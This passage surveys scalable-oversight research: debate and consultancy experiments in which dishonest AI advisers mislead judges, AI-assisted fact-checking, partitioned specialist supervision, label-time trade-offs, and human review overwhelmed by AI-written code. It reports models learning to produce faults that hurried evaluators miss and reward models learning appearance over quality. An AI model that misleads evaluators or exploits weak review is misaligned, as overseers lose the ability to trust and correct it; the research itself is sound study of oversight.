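Withholding a document from a judge is a poor way to model a judge who lacks ability, and the transcripts help to explain why. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge itself had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. A judge can miss a flaw in reasoning even when it is visible, which is a different problem from not being shown a passage.

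When the text is hidden from the judge, every quotation reduces the debaters' advantage, and a long enough debate would reveal the whole story, whereas a debater who reasons better than the judge keeps that advantage however long the debate lasts. A word search can also show whether a sentence appears in a story, but no equally simple program can show whether an ordinary argument is sound.

One of the nine tasks uses GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but lets the debaters read and quote from an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The judge is then at a disadvantage because they can't see that document, rather than because they have less ability. Kenton and colleagues note that this makes the task much simpler. An expert has already done the reasoning, and the judge only has to recognise it.

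Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, also argue that withholding information is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability. They tested weak AI judges on expert-level exam questions without hiding any information. After a standard debate between two advisers, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the advisers could change their minds and try to agree. This method assumes that both advisers are sincerely looking for the right answer, so it doesn't protect against one that isn't.

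Hidden-text results are still good evidence for some real tasks, because a hidden text is a fair model of material too long to read in full. Someone reviewing a large software project, for example, may understand any page of the code but be unable to read it all. Michael and colleagues make a similar point about scientific questions whose sources are far too long to fit into a debate.

### Debate for a judge who sees everything

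*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who has all the material. One AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

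The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are correct. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and had no significant effect in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic's opening statement produced practically all of the gain, and further rounds added nothing.

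In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge was without a critic, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. Neither was true of the two unsuccessful pairings, where judges tended to cite the critic's opinion as evidence. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

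The experiment can't show which of the two conditions matters more, because it had five pairings and the conditions failed together. The successful judges also scored within three points of the critic, so the gain may have come largely from following a model that was better at the task. The critics were free to agree or disagree, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a critic tries to mislead the judge.

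Those judges were all AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people also gained from debate, although neither side had a source text. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, with three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, which helps explain why the judges did worse than chance before the debate. Afterward, they were still right only 57.6% of the time, far below the 84% and 88% that human judges reached with verified quotations. The questions and the judges differ too much to attribute this gap to the quotations alone.

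Among AI judges given the same debates, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

### What the judge has to be able to check

A judge needs at least one fact that they can confirm without trusting either debater. In the reading experiments, this fact was the wording of the story. For a computer program, it can be an input that produces the wrong output, since the judge can work through that one case. For a visual puzzle, it can be a square that doesn't fit the proposed rule. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for debates in mathematics and experimental data for debates in physics. Without such a fact, each debater can give a consistent account, and the judge can only choose the one that sounds better. In one misjudged debate that Kenton and colleagues analysed, the judge could not have reached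 a sound verdict without verified outside information.

Some knowledge is hard to check in this way, because a model may have learned it from training data without being able to trace it to a source it could quote. The tested stories are also short compared with real evidence, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for a scientific question that depends on a large body of published research. The check also helps only if judges use it, and some of their AI judges believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

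Authentic quotations are not enough if one side chooses them all. In the alien-ship example, a lone adviser defending the bounty hunters could quote the line about the displeased masters and leave out the one about questioning the passengers. To uncover the omission, the judge would have to think of asking what the masters want, and even then the adviser could reply with another genuine but irrelevant line. In a debate, the opponent could reveal the omission simply by quoting the missing line.

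When judges in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies chose the wrong answer, 52% of the time they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Dishonest advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the most common error was also failing to get the key quotations. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as AI consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as AI debaters became more persuasive.

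In a debate, the judge depends on the honest debater to find the decisive passage. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater did not present important evidence. Khan and colleagues likewise found that wrong verdicts in debate usually happened because the honest debater argued weakly, mostly by choosing quotations poorly.

In these consultancies the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, which is harsher than ordinary use. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On tasks with a source text, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, but the AI judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Training on such verdicts would reward its mistakes along with its correct answers. When an opponent challenged the chosen answer,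 the judges were much better at spotting wrong choices, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

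## How much subject knowledge does an evaluator need, and can AI assistance supply it?

A confirmed quotation helps a judge only if they understand it, and people without the relevant training gain surprisingly little from half an hour with a search engine. An AI assistant can supply some of the missing knowledge, but it also passes on its mistakes, which are hard for these people to notice.

The best-known measurement comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they had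 unrestricted web access and averaged more than 30 minutes per question. Guessing would have scored 25%, since each question has four options.

Rein and colleagues wanted questions that are hard to answer by searching, so their result doesn't show how often search fails on ordinary specialised questions. But it suggests that time and access to information are poor substitutes for training when a question is hard. A search returns many pages, and readers need some of the knowledge they lack to choose between them and combine their contents. GPQA also tests whether people can find an answer, whereas a judge in a debate has the easier job of recognising which of two answers is better supported.

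### Where expertise runs out

Specialists do worse outside a narrow area. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered the same 600 chemistry questions and averaged 73.3%, but one of them scored 94.1% on the questions within his own domain. An evaluator's qualifications therefore need to be more specific than "chemist". Majority voting was much more accurate than the average chemist, with at least five of the eight choosing the intended answer on 94.0% of the questions. Voting worked because the chemists tended to make different mistakes. On the 414 questions that two or three of them got wrong, they chose different wrong answers 77.5% of the time.

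AI models have meanwhile overtaken the specialists on GPQA. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the best model scored 39% when the questions came out, and that the leading reasoning models passed the expert range within about a year. The specialists scored only 65%, or 74% if we disregard mistakes they later recognised.

The comparison is also inexact. Developers usually test models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the 65% and 34% figures beside that subset. But Rein and colleagues kept a question for Diamond only if both of the specialists who checked it had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had not, so 65% is probably too low an estimate of experts' accuracy on Diamond.

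The results of other comparisons depend heavily on what resources the experts may use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a test on 304 difficult medical cases in which an AI system scored 80% to 85.5% and 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues, as a doctor facing such a case normally would.

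Even with these reservations, a specialist can no longer assume that they know more than the model whose answer they are checking. The problem is worse where nobody knows the answer. *UQ* (2025) collected unsolved questions and used an automated check to select promising answers from AI models. The researchers then looked for specialists, or the people who had originally asked the questions, to verify 144 of these answers. They got verdicts on 91 and none on the other 53. Among the answers with verdicts, most models' answers were wrong.

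### Borrowing knowledge from an unreliable assistant

In a 2022 sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues tested whether people could get missing knowledge from a chat assistant that often made mistakes. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, which is small and weak by current standards. The experiment used specialised exam questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from school, university and professional practice exams, and timed reading questions from QuALITY. Participants answered 100 questions with the assistant, then 100 different ones without any outside help. They could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation if they suspected it was stuck on an error.

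| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimate for experts, or for readers without a time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

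A single person using the assistant beat the model's best score by about 10 points on both tasks, so people were not just copying its answers. They wrote in their notes that, on the exam questions, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and individual facts before showing it the whole question, because an early wrong answer tended to stick in their minds. They also asked about each option in a new conversation to see whether the replies were consistent. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked it up.

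On the exam questions, the assistant closed a little more than half of the gap between one unaided person and the expert estimate. That estimate is a guess by MMLU's creators about how a committee of experts would do, so the fraction is rough.

Participants also became overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the questions, and 81% of those answers were right. If a developer trained a model on those answers, almost one in five would be wrong. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept confident, plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to challenge them.

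Combining four people's answers raised the accuracy of assisted participants by 9 points on the reading task, but by less than 3 points on the exam questions. This may be because readers could check the assistant against the story, so their remaining errors differed from person to person. On the exam questions, all four people relied on the same model for facts they couldn't check, so one false claim could mislead them all. The experiment had only four people on each task, which is too few to confirm this explanation.

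Bowman and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they set out to show only that such studies are possible. They needed tasks on which careful people do badly alone but better with a model's help, and both tasks qualified. They chose chatting with the model as the simplest available method, and they don't claim that it would be good enough for supervising more capable systems. The conditions were also easier than in real oversight. Every question had one clearly correct option, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of using the assistant worked. A real evaluator would have to judge whether a method was reliable without that feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much here, since assisted participants improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of their questions.

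### Evidence without the verdict

An assistant can offer an evaluator its sources, its reasoning, its conclusion, or all of these. Google DeepMind's Rater Assist team compared these options for fact-checking a chatbot's answers, a task many developers already need people to do. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described the work in 2024, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results.

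The team took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority of three labels counted as correct. The team then built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

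This AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Crowdworkers, whom the team had not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when several of them voted. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' vote was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to the crowdworkers and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

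The team then gave crowdworkers different parts of the AI's output for these harder sentences. Bridgers (2024) explained in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that an average can hide the effects of such help. Raters trust the assistant too much if they improve when it is right but get worse when it is wrong, and too little if they still make mistakes when it is right. The same assistant can cause both problems.

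When crowdworkers saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they were right 86% of the time on sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. On sentences the AI had misjudged, they did significantly worse than people working alone. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. This happened even though the crowdworkers were warned that the AI could be wrong and were offered a bonus for accurate work.

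Showing people only the search results and selected quotations worked better. Overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine forms of assistance. Accuracy rose to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people working alone. Search results without the quotations made no difference. The assistant therefore helped by finding the relevant passage, and people did better when they drew the conclusion themselves.

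The team also tried a simple form of debate, in which crowdworkers saw one AI report arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. Their accuracy was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly lower than that of people working alone. The raters were not misled when the AI was wrong, but they didn't benefit when it was right either. Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the reports, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The team had not trained the model to argue both sides, so this is weak evidence against debate. Still, Parrish and colleagues found a similar pattern with stories, where excerpts helped and arguments added nothing.

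The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with votes from people who had seen the quotations, compared with 89.3% when people worked alone. Some of this gain probably came from practice, because the later experiment was open to people who had taken part in the earlier ones. In a further round, crowdworkers without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. By then they had learned how to check facts, and the quotations no longer helped them significantly. Showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

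The 62% cut-off could also make the system look slightly better than it is, because the team chose it using the same sentences they used to measure the result. A developer would have to choose the cut-off on one set of cases and test it on another. The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, because people never review the errors it makes with high confidence.

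Researchers from this programme have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to spend its first six months building better judges from combinations of people and AI.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

For some questions, no one person has all the necessary knowledge, but several people each have part of it. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from judgements like this.

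Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, one affecting the heart, one the lungs, one the kidneys and one the nerves. For every case, the researchers choose one of four specialists at random and ask only whether the diagnosis in that specialist's field is correct. A yes gives the researchers the full answer, while a no rules out one option. With 400 cases, they can expect about 100 full answers and 300 cases with one option ruled out.

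Suppose the AI system is right in 70% of those 300 cases, although the researchers don't know this. In the 210 cases it gets right, its answer never matches the option that the specialist ruled out. In the other 90, it chose one of three wrong options and the specialist ruled out one of the same three at random, so the two match in about a third of these cases, or 30.

The researchers see only that the AI chose a ruled-out option in 30 of 300 cases, or 10%. They multiply this by three, because only a third of the AI's errors show up as matches, and get an error rate of 30% and an accuracy of 70%. With K options, the formula is:

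accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of cases in which the AI chose the ruled-out option)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions, but it is less precise than one from full answers. In this example, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points if the researchers had full answers for all 300 cases. To match the precision of 100 full answers, they would need about 386 cases with one option ruled out. Yin and colleagues also give ways to combine the two kinds of answers, so the researchers can still use the 100 confirmed diagnoses.

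The specialist must be chosen at random, because specialists who could pick their own cases might rule out only obviously wrong options. An AI system that avoided the obvious errors but made many subtle ones would then never choose a ruled-out option, and the formula would give it an accuracy of 100%. Specialists' mistakes also distort the estimate. If the cardiologist wrongly rules out a heart condition that the AI correctly diagnosed, the formula counts that case as three errors.

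The method also needs a fixed list of options, each belonging to one specialist, and an open-ended research plan or a large piece of software has no such list. It can estimate that a system is right 70% of the time, but it can't identify which answers are right. Yin and colleagues nevertheless use the estimate for training as well as evaluation. They use an automated search to try different designs for an AI agent and keep those with higher estimated accuracy, and they report that this improved the agent's performance.

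### Reviewers who had worked on the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose evaluators who knew about as much about the subject as anyone could. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper answering each question. The original papers' lead authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

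David Africa and Viet Nguyen each rejected the paper they reviewed. Africa gave the paper on controlling language models' personalities 2 out of 6 and said he was confident in his verdict. Nguyen gave 1 out of 6 to the paper on detecting when changes in the data have made a certain kind of prediction model less accurate, and said he was absolutely certain.

Some of their objections drew on knowledge that an outsider would probably lack. Nguyen recognised that the method the agent presented as its own contribution was either the same as one published method or a fraction of another. He knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so he could accept that result while rejecting the agent's conclusion that no such signal could work. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a competing method when the original code was public. Africa knew that the harmful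 behaviour the agent had failed to produce is hard to produce anyway, and suspected that the agent's small, hand-made training sets were largely to blame. Both had spent months on their questions and knew which approaches had been worth trying.

A careful reader from another field could spot other faults, such as treating a few failed attempts as proof that something is impossible, or writing prose too dense to follow. AI reviewers that the agent consulted had pointed out many of the same problems, including the hand-picked examples. But they listed these problems alongside many minor complaints, and the agent gave them all similar weight, adding caveats instead of changing its approach. The agent's own AI reviewer usually returned a "weak reject", which was milder than the authors' verdicts, and one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. In these two cases, the specialists'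 main advantage was knowing which faults were fatal.

Ordinary peer review is a weaker standard. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to check every line, and that many of them review work outside their specialty. In 2014 and again in 2021, the conference had two committees assess the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

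Close involvement with a question can also bias a reviewer. Africa and Nguyen had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own paper, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a review. But a different approach to the same question could miss that point and still be good research. Both reviewers were also co-authors of the study, and some members of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

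The two rejections are credible because the faults were serious and the reviews explain them in detail. Kirgis and colleagues also published the reviews, so other specialists can examine the reasoning. But two cases give little idea of how accurate such reviewers are in general. Neither paper was good, so we can't tell whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one or would have rejected everything. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviewers, and it applies to the human ones too. A better test would be blind reviews that mix the agents' papers with good papers by other people on the same questions, but each review takes days from someone who has already spent months on the question.

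## Does more time make judgements more accurate, and how should it be spent?

AISI lists as an open problem whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts training, since slower raters produce fewer labels (recorded verdicts such as "program A is better than program B"). In an hour, a rater can produce twelve labels at five minutes each or two at half an hour each. The answer depends on how much the extra time improves accuracy and whether training benefits more from that improvement than from additional labels.

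Extra time usually makes judgements more accurate, but the size of the gain varies greatly. It seems to depend mostly on whether the judge gets new information in that time. For training, many quick labels can be as useful as a few careful ones, as long as the errors in the quick ones are random.

### What extra minutes buy

In the most direct test, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*) asked people to answer the same question three times, with more time for each answer. In one task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another minute to revise it and then three more minutes. In the other task, they used a search engine to judge whether a political statement was true,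 and the three periods were 30 seconds, 90 seconds and six minutes. More than 800 people took part, and they gave every answer as a probability.

The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People often began at 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other as they thought. Those who were confident at the start were less likely to change their answers.

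The design may understate the value of time. People could stop early, so some of the "slow" answers took 30 seconds or less. They were also revising their own first answers, which may have made them reluctant to change them much. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset had serious flaws, and recommended tasks that need more research and where each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer.

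The gain from time was much larger in *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the collection of reading questions that many debate experiments use. *QuALITY* checked each question in two ways. In the timed check, people read the question and its four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and 5 more to choose an answer. They were right 48.2% of the time. In the untimed check, people from the same pool of workers read the whole passage and were right 91.2% of the time.

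This difference of 43 percentage points is larger than we should expect in ordinary work, because Pang and colleagues paid the question writers a bonus for each question that most hurried readers got wrong and most careful readers got right. The careful readers' score of 91.2% is also slightly inflated, because their own votes helped decide which answers counted as correct. Those answers still seem sound, since the majority vote of three new readers matched them 93.5% of the time.

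Untimed workers spent only about 50 to 60 minutes on a passage and its 20 questions, or roughly three minutes per question, including time spent rating each question's quality. Most of the benefit probably came from reading the passage once, which helped with all 20 questions. A developer could save time in the same way by having a judge give many verdicts on one document or codebase before moving to another.

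Practice also made people more accurate in the same amount of time. Accuracy in the 45-second check rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because workers found better ways to search. A time limit that is too short for a beginner may therefore be enough for someone who has done the task for a few weeks.

More time improved accuracy most for people who had not yet read the relevant text, and less for people estimating from memory. The GPQA results suggest that it helps little when people lack the background to use what they find.

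### What a quick label is worth

Suppose a developer has 100 hours of judges' time and can buy labels at three speeds. The accuracy figures here are invented.

| Time per label | Accuracy | Labels in 100 hours | Equivalent number of perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 65% | 1,200 | 108 |
| 30 minutes | 85% | 200 | 98 |
| 2 hours | 95% | 50 | 41 |

The last column is the number of labels multiplied by (2p − 1)², where p is the accuracy. To see why, suppose the developer wants to know how often a new model writes better programs than an old one, and the true figure is 60%. Judges who are right 65% of the time will prefer the new model's program in 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of comparisons. Their errors shrink the new model's measured margin above an even split from 10 points to 3.

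In general, random errors multiply such a lead by 2p − 1, which is 0.3 here. They leave the chance variation in the verdicts about the same size, and that variation falls only with the square root of the number of labels. To see the smaller lead equally clearly, the developer needs 1/0.3², or about 11, times as many labels, so each quick label is worth about 0.09 of a perfect one. This calculation is most accurate when the two models are closely matched. If one is nearly always better, inaccurate labels are worth less than the formula gives.

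The five-minute labels rank first in the table, but only narrowly. If the five-minute judges were right 64% of the time instead of 65%, their labels would be worth 94 perfect ones, and the half-hour labels would rank first. The two-hour labels could not rank first even if they were all correct, because there are only 50 of them.

### When quick errors point the same way

The ranking can reverse if the quick judges' errors are systematic. Suppose they always choose the program that looks better, and the worse program looks better in 35% of comparisons. They are still right 65% of the time, but a reward model trained on their verdicts will learn to score appearance. Increasing the number of labels from 1,200 to a million will not correct its errors on that 35% of comparisons.

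The weight in the table can't reveal this problem, because squaring removes the sign. A judge who is always wrong has p = 0, and (2 × 0 − 1)² is 1, the same as for a judge who is always right. Labels from the judge who is always wrong are useful only to someone who knows to reverse them.

Even a slight bias in the five-minute labels can make slower labels the better choice. In the comparison of the two models, chance alone would typically put the developer's estimate of the 60% figure off by 4.8 percentage points with the five-minute labels, 5.0 with the half-hour labels and 7.7 with the two-hour labels. The developer has to scale up the 3-point lead in the five-minute labels to recover the true 10-point lead, which also scales up any bias. If as few as 5 or 6 of the 1,200 five-minute labels consistently go to the wrong model because it writes tidier code, the half-hour labels give a better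 estimate. With about 22 such labels, the two-hour labels also give a better estimate. This assumes that the slower judges don't share the bias.

Hurried judgement often produces errors of this kind. Evans and colleagues give the example of a video lecture that seems useful at first but is full of mistakes, which a viewer would discover only by tracking down the sources. Everyone who clicks "like" after 30 seconds makes the same error. Training can make the problem worse, as in Wen and colleagues' study, where models learned to produce faults that hurried evaluators missed.

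Evans and colleagues suggest collecting many fast judgements and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow judgements from the available data. The slow judgements can show where the fast ones are reliable. For the same budget, this mixture may achieve more than slow judgements alone.

Their own test of this idea was inconclusive. They kept only about 3% of the slow judgements in the training data and measured how well several methods predicted held-out slow judgements. On the estimation task, the mean squared error of one of the best methods, a simple regression, rose from 0.098 to 0.114. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138, so the regression kept more than half of its advantage over that constant guess. On the political statements, the error rose from 0.123 to 0.127, compared with 0.137 for always predicting 50%. The methods were only slightly better than a constant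 guess there even with all the slow labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. Also, the test measured how well the methods predicted people's judgements after reflection, which are not always correct.

### Which questions deserve the time

A judge who can decide how long to spend on each question faces a speed-accuracy trade-off. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard description of this trade-off, the judge collects noisy evidence that points to the right answer on average, and decides once the running total for one option reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes decisions slower but reduces errors.

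For a choice between two options, the model gives:

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2zA))

average decision time = z × tanh(zA)

A is the amount of evidence that arrives per minute, and z is the threshold, expressed as the number of minutes needed to reach it without noise.

AISI suggests that very hard and very easy choices should both be made quickly, citing *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (Masís, Chapman and colleagues, 2023). Masís and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a multiple-choice quiz that pays for each correct answer. People who know the subject should take some time over each question, but people who know nothing about it should guess as many answers as they can, because thinking won't improve their guesses and leaves time for fewer of them. Very easy questions need little time because the evidence builds up almost at once.

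This rule is right for someone who wants as many correct answers per hour as possible, but a person producing training labels has a different aim. A guess in a two-option quiz earns money half the time, whereas a guessed label has p = 50% and a weight of zero. The table below applies the formulas to three invented questions, assuming a minute is lost between questions. The evidence per minute (A) is 100 for the easy question, 2.5 for the moderate one and 0.1 for the hard one.

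| Question | Best thinking time for correct answers per hour | Best thinking time for label value per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 seconds (99.5% right) | 2 seconds (99.9% right) |
| Moderate | 11 seconds (82% right) | 37 seconds (97% right) |
| Hard | 1 second (52% right) | Nearly 5 minutes (82% right) |

To produce useful labels, judges should spend either much more time on a hard question or none at all. An hour spent on hard questions, at nearly five minutes each, produces labels equivalent to about 4 perfect ones, while an hour on moderate questions produces the equivalent of about 32. A judge who could choose freely would therefore skip the hard questions. But scalable oversight is meant for hard questions, and labels on easy ones may teach an AI system only what it has already learned.

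The model also assumes that evidence keeps arriving for as long as the judge thinks, which isn't true of a judge who can't follow the material.

Masís and colleagues trained 26 rats to tell two kinds of visual object apart for a reward of water. Once trained, the rats came close to the best possible balance of speed and accuracy. Early in training, however, they took longer to decide than would have earned them the most water at the time. The researchers argue that this paid off because longer viewing speeds up learning.

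To test this, they made 12 trained rats learn a new pair of objects, requiring some to respond more slowly than their own average and others more quickly. The slow group learned faster. It earned water at a lower rate at first, but overtook the fast group about halfway through the experiment. In another experiment, the rats slowed down for new objects that they could learn to distinguish. When the images were transparent or nearly so, the rats slowed down only briefly and then responded faster than they had before.

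This suggests that a new evaluator should spend longer on the first few hundred judgements than the value of those labels alone would justify. But rats making visual choices differ greatly from people reviewing code. The rats also found out after every choice whether they had been right, and evaluators of difficult work usually don't.

Evaluators also have to divide their time within a single judgement. In *Adaptive Sampling of Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Cassey, Evens and colleagues, 2013), people compared the directions of two patterns of moving dots but could watch only one at a time. When the total time is fixed, the most accurate strategy is to divide it in proportion to how noisy each pattern is, and people did spend more time on the noisier one. By analogy, someone with ten minutes to compare two arguments should spend most of that time on the argument they find less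 clear. Skipping the difficult material makes sense only when they can move on to another question.

A judge must guess how hard a question is before deciding how long to spend on it. AISI asks whether people can learn to do this when they judge AI outputs. Their first impression could help, since participants in the study by Evans and colleagues tended to change uncertain answers more than confident ones. But giving extra time only to uncertain judges would miss the cases where everyone is confidently wrong, so some confident verdicts should also be checked slowly.

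### When the work arrives faster than people can review it

Reviewers often can't choose how long to spend because the work keeps arriving. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

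By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that reviewers approved without comment stayed near 50%. The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment, as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention.

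The available signs of quality barely changed. Developers still merged most of the pull requests, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Within one or two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn against concluding more. A steady merge rate proves little if reviewers have become more lenient. Because the total number of changes is growing, the number of reversals can rise even while their share falls, and the number did rise. Neither measure captures unnoticed defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes.

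The study doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the code, either. A reviewer may approve a change without comment after half an hour of close reading or after a glance. Its measures of review time run from the first review until the pull request is merged or closed, so they include hours when nobody was looking at the code. To find out whether the reviewers had become less accurate, researchers would have to plant known faults or have experts review a sample of the changes again.

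Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown and human reviewers write fewer comments per line. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If they are right, a shortage of reviewing time is the more urgent problem, even for evaluators with all the knowledge they need.

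They propose examining a small sample in depth. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or a change to a system and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people would have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI, but wouldn't be expected to explain things about AI models that the whole field doesn't understand. If they failed, they would have to stop developing that work and hold back any release that depended on it until they had fixed the problem.

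Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, even with work that auditors never examine. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. No developer has yet tested the audits. Like any random spot checks, they could easily miss a single bad change among thousands.

Adding hours may not restore careful review either. AISI points out that people auditing an AI system for rare failures see almost nothing but harmless actions, which makes it hard to stay attentive. The tenth hour of such work is probably less useful than the first, so counting every hour equally will overstate what long shifts can achieve.

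### Questions that may need years

A critic objected to Irving that some questions may need more deliberation than any training scheme can allow. Irving's team at AISI had published a sketch of a safety case for debate, which is a structured argument that a system trained through debate would be safe to use.

The critic worried that debates would lead human judges to questions unlike any they had considered. Judges might then give confused answers, or fall for arguments that work on people the way jailbreaks work on chatbots. People have a general method for handling unfamiliar questions, philosophical reasoning, but it is very slow and may be hard for a machine to learn. The critic also feared that AI would change society faster than people could think through the changes.

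Irving broadly agreed with these concerns. His main answer was to limit what judges have to decide. If people are right most of the time about familiar questions, a debate scheme could detect when it is moving too far from those questions and report that it is uncertain. He admitted that this could fail in practice if the questions on which people most need advice are all unfamiliar, because a system that keeps reporting uncertainty would lose out to less cautious ones.

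He also suggested turning part of a subject into code or formal proofs. People would check the formal version against cases they understand, and later questions would need less human judgement. The critic replied that nobody can quickly become confident that such a version is correct. Several formal theories in philosophy, including theories of rational decision-making, looked good at first, but longer study showed they were flawed.

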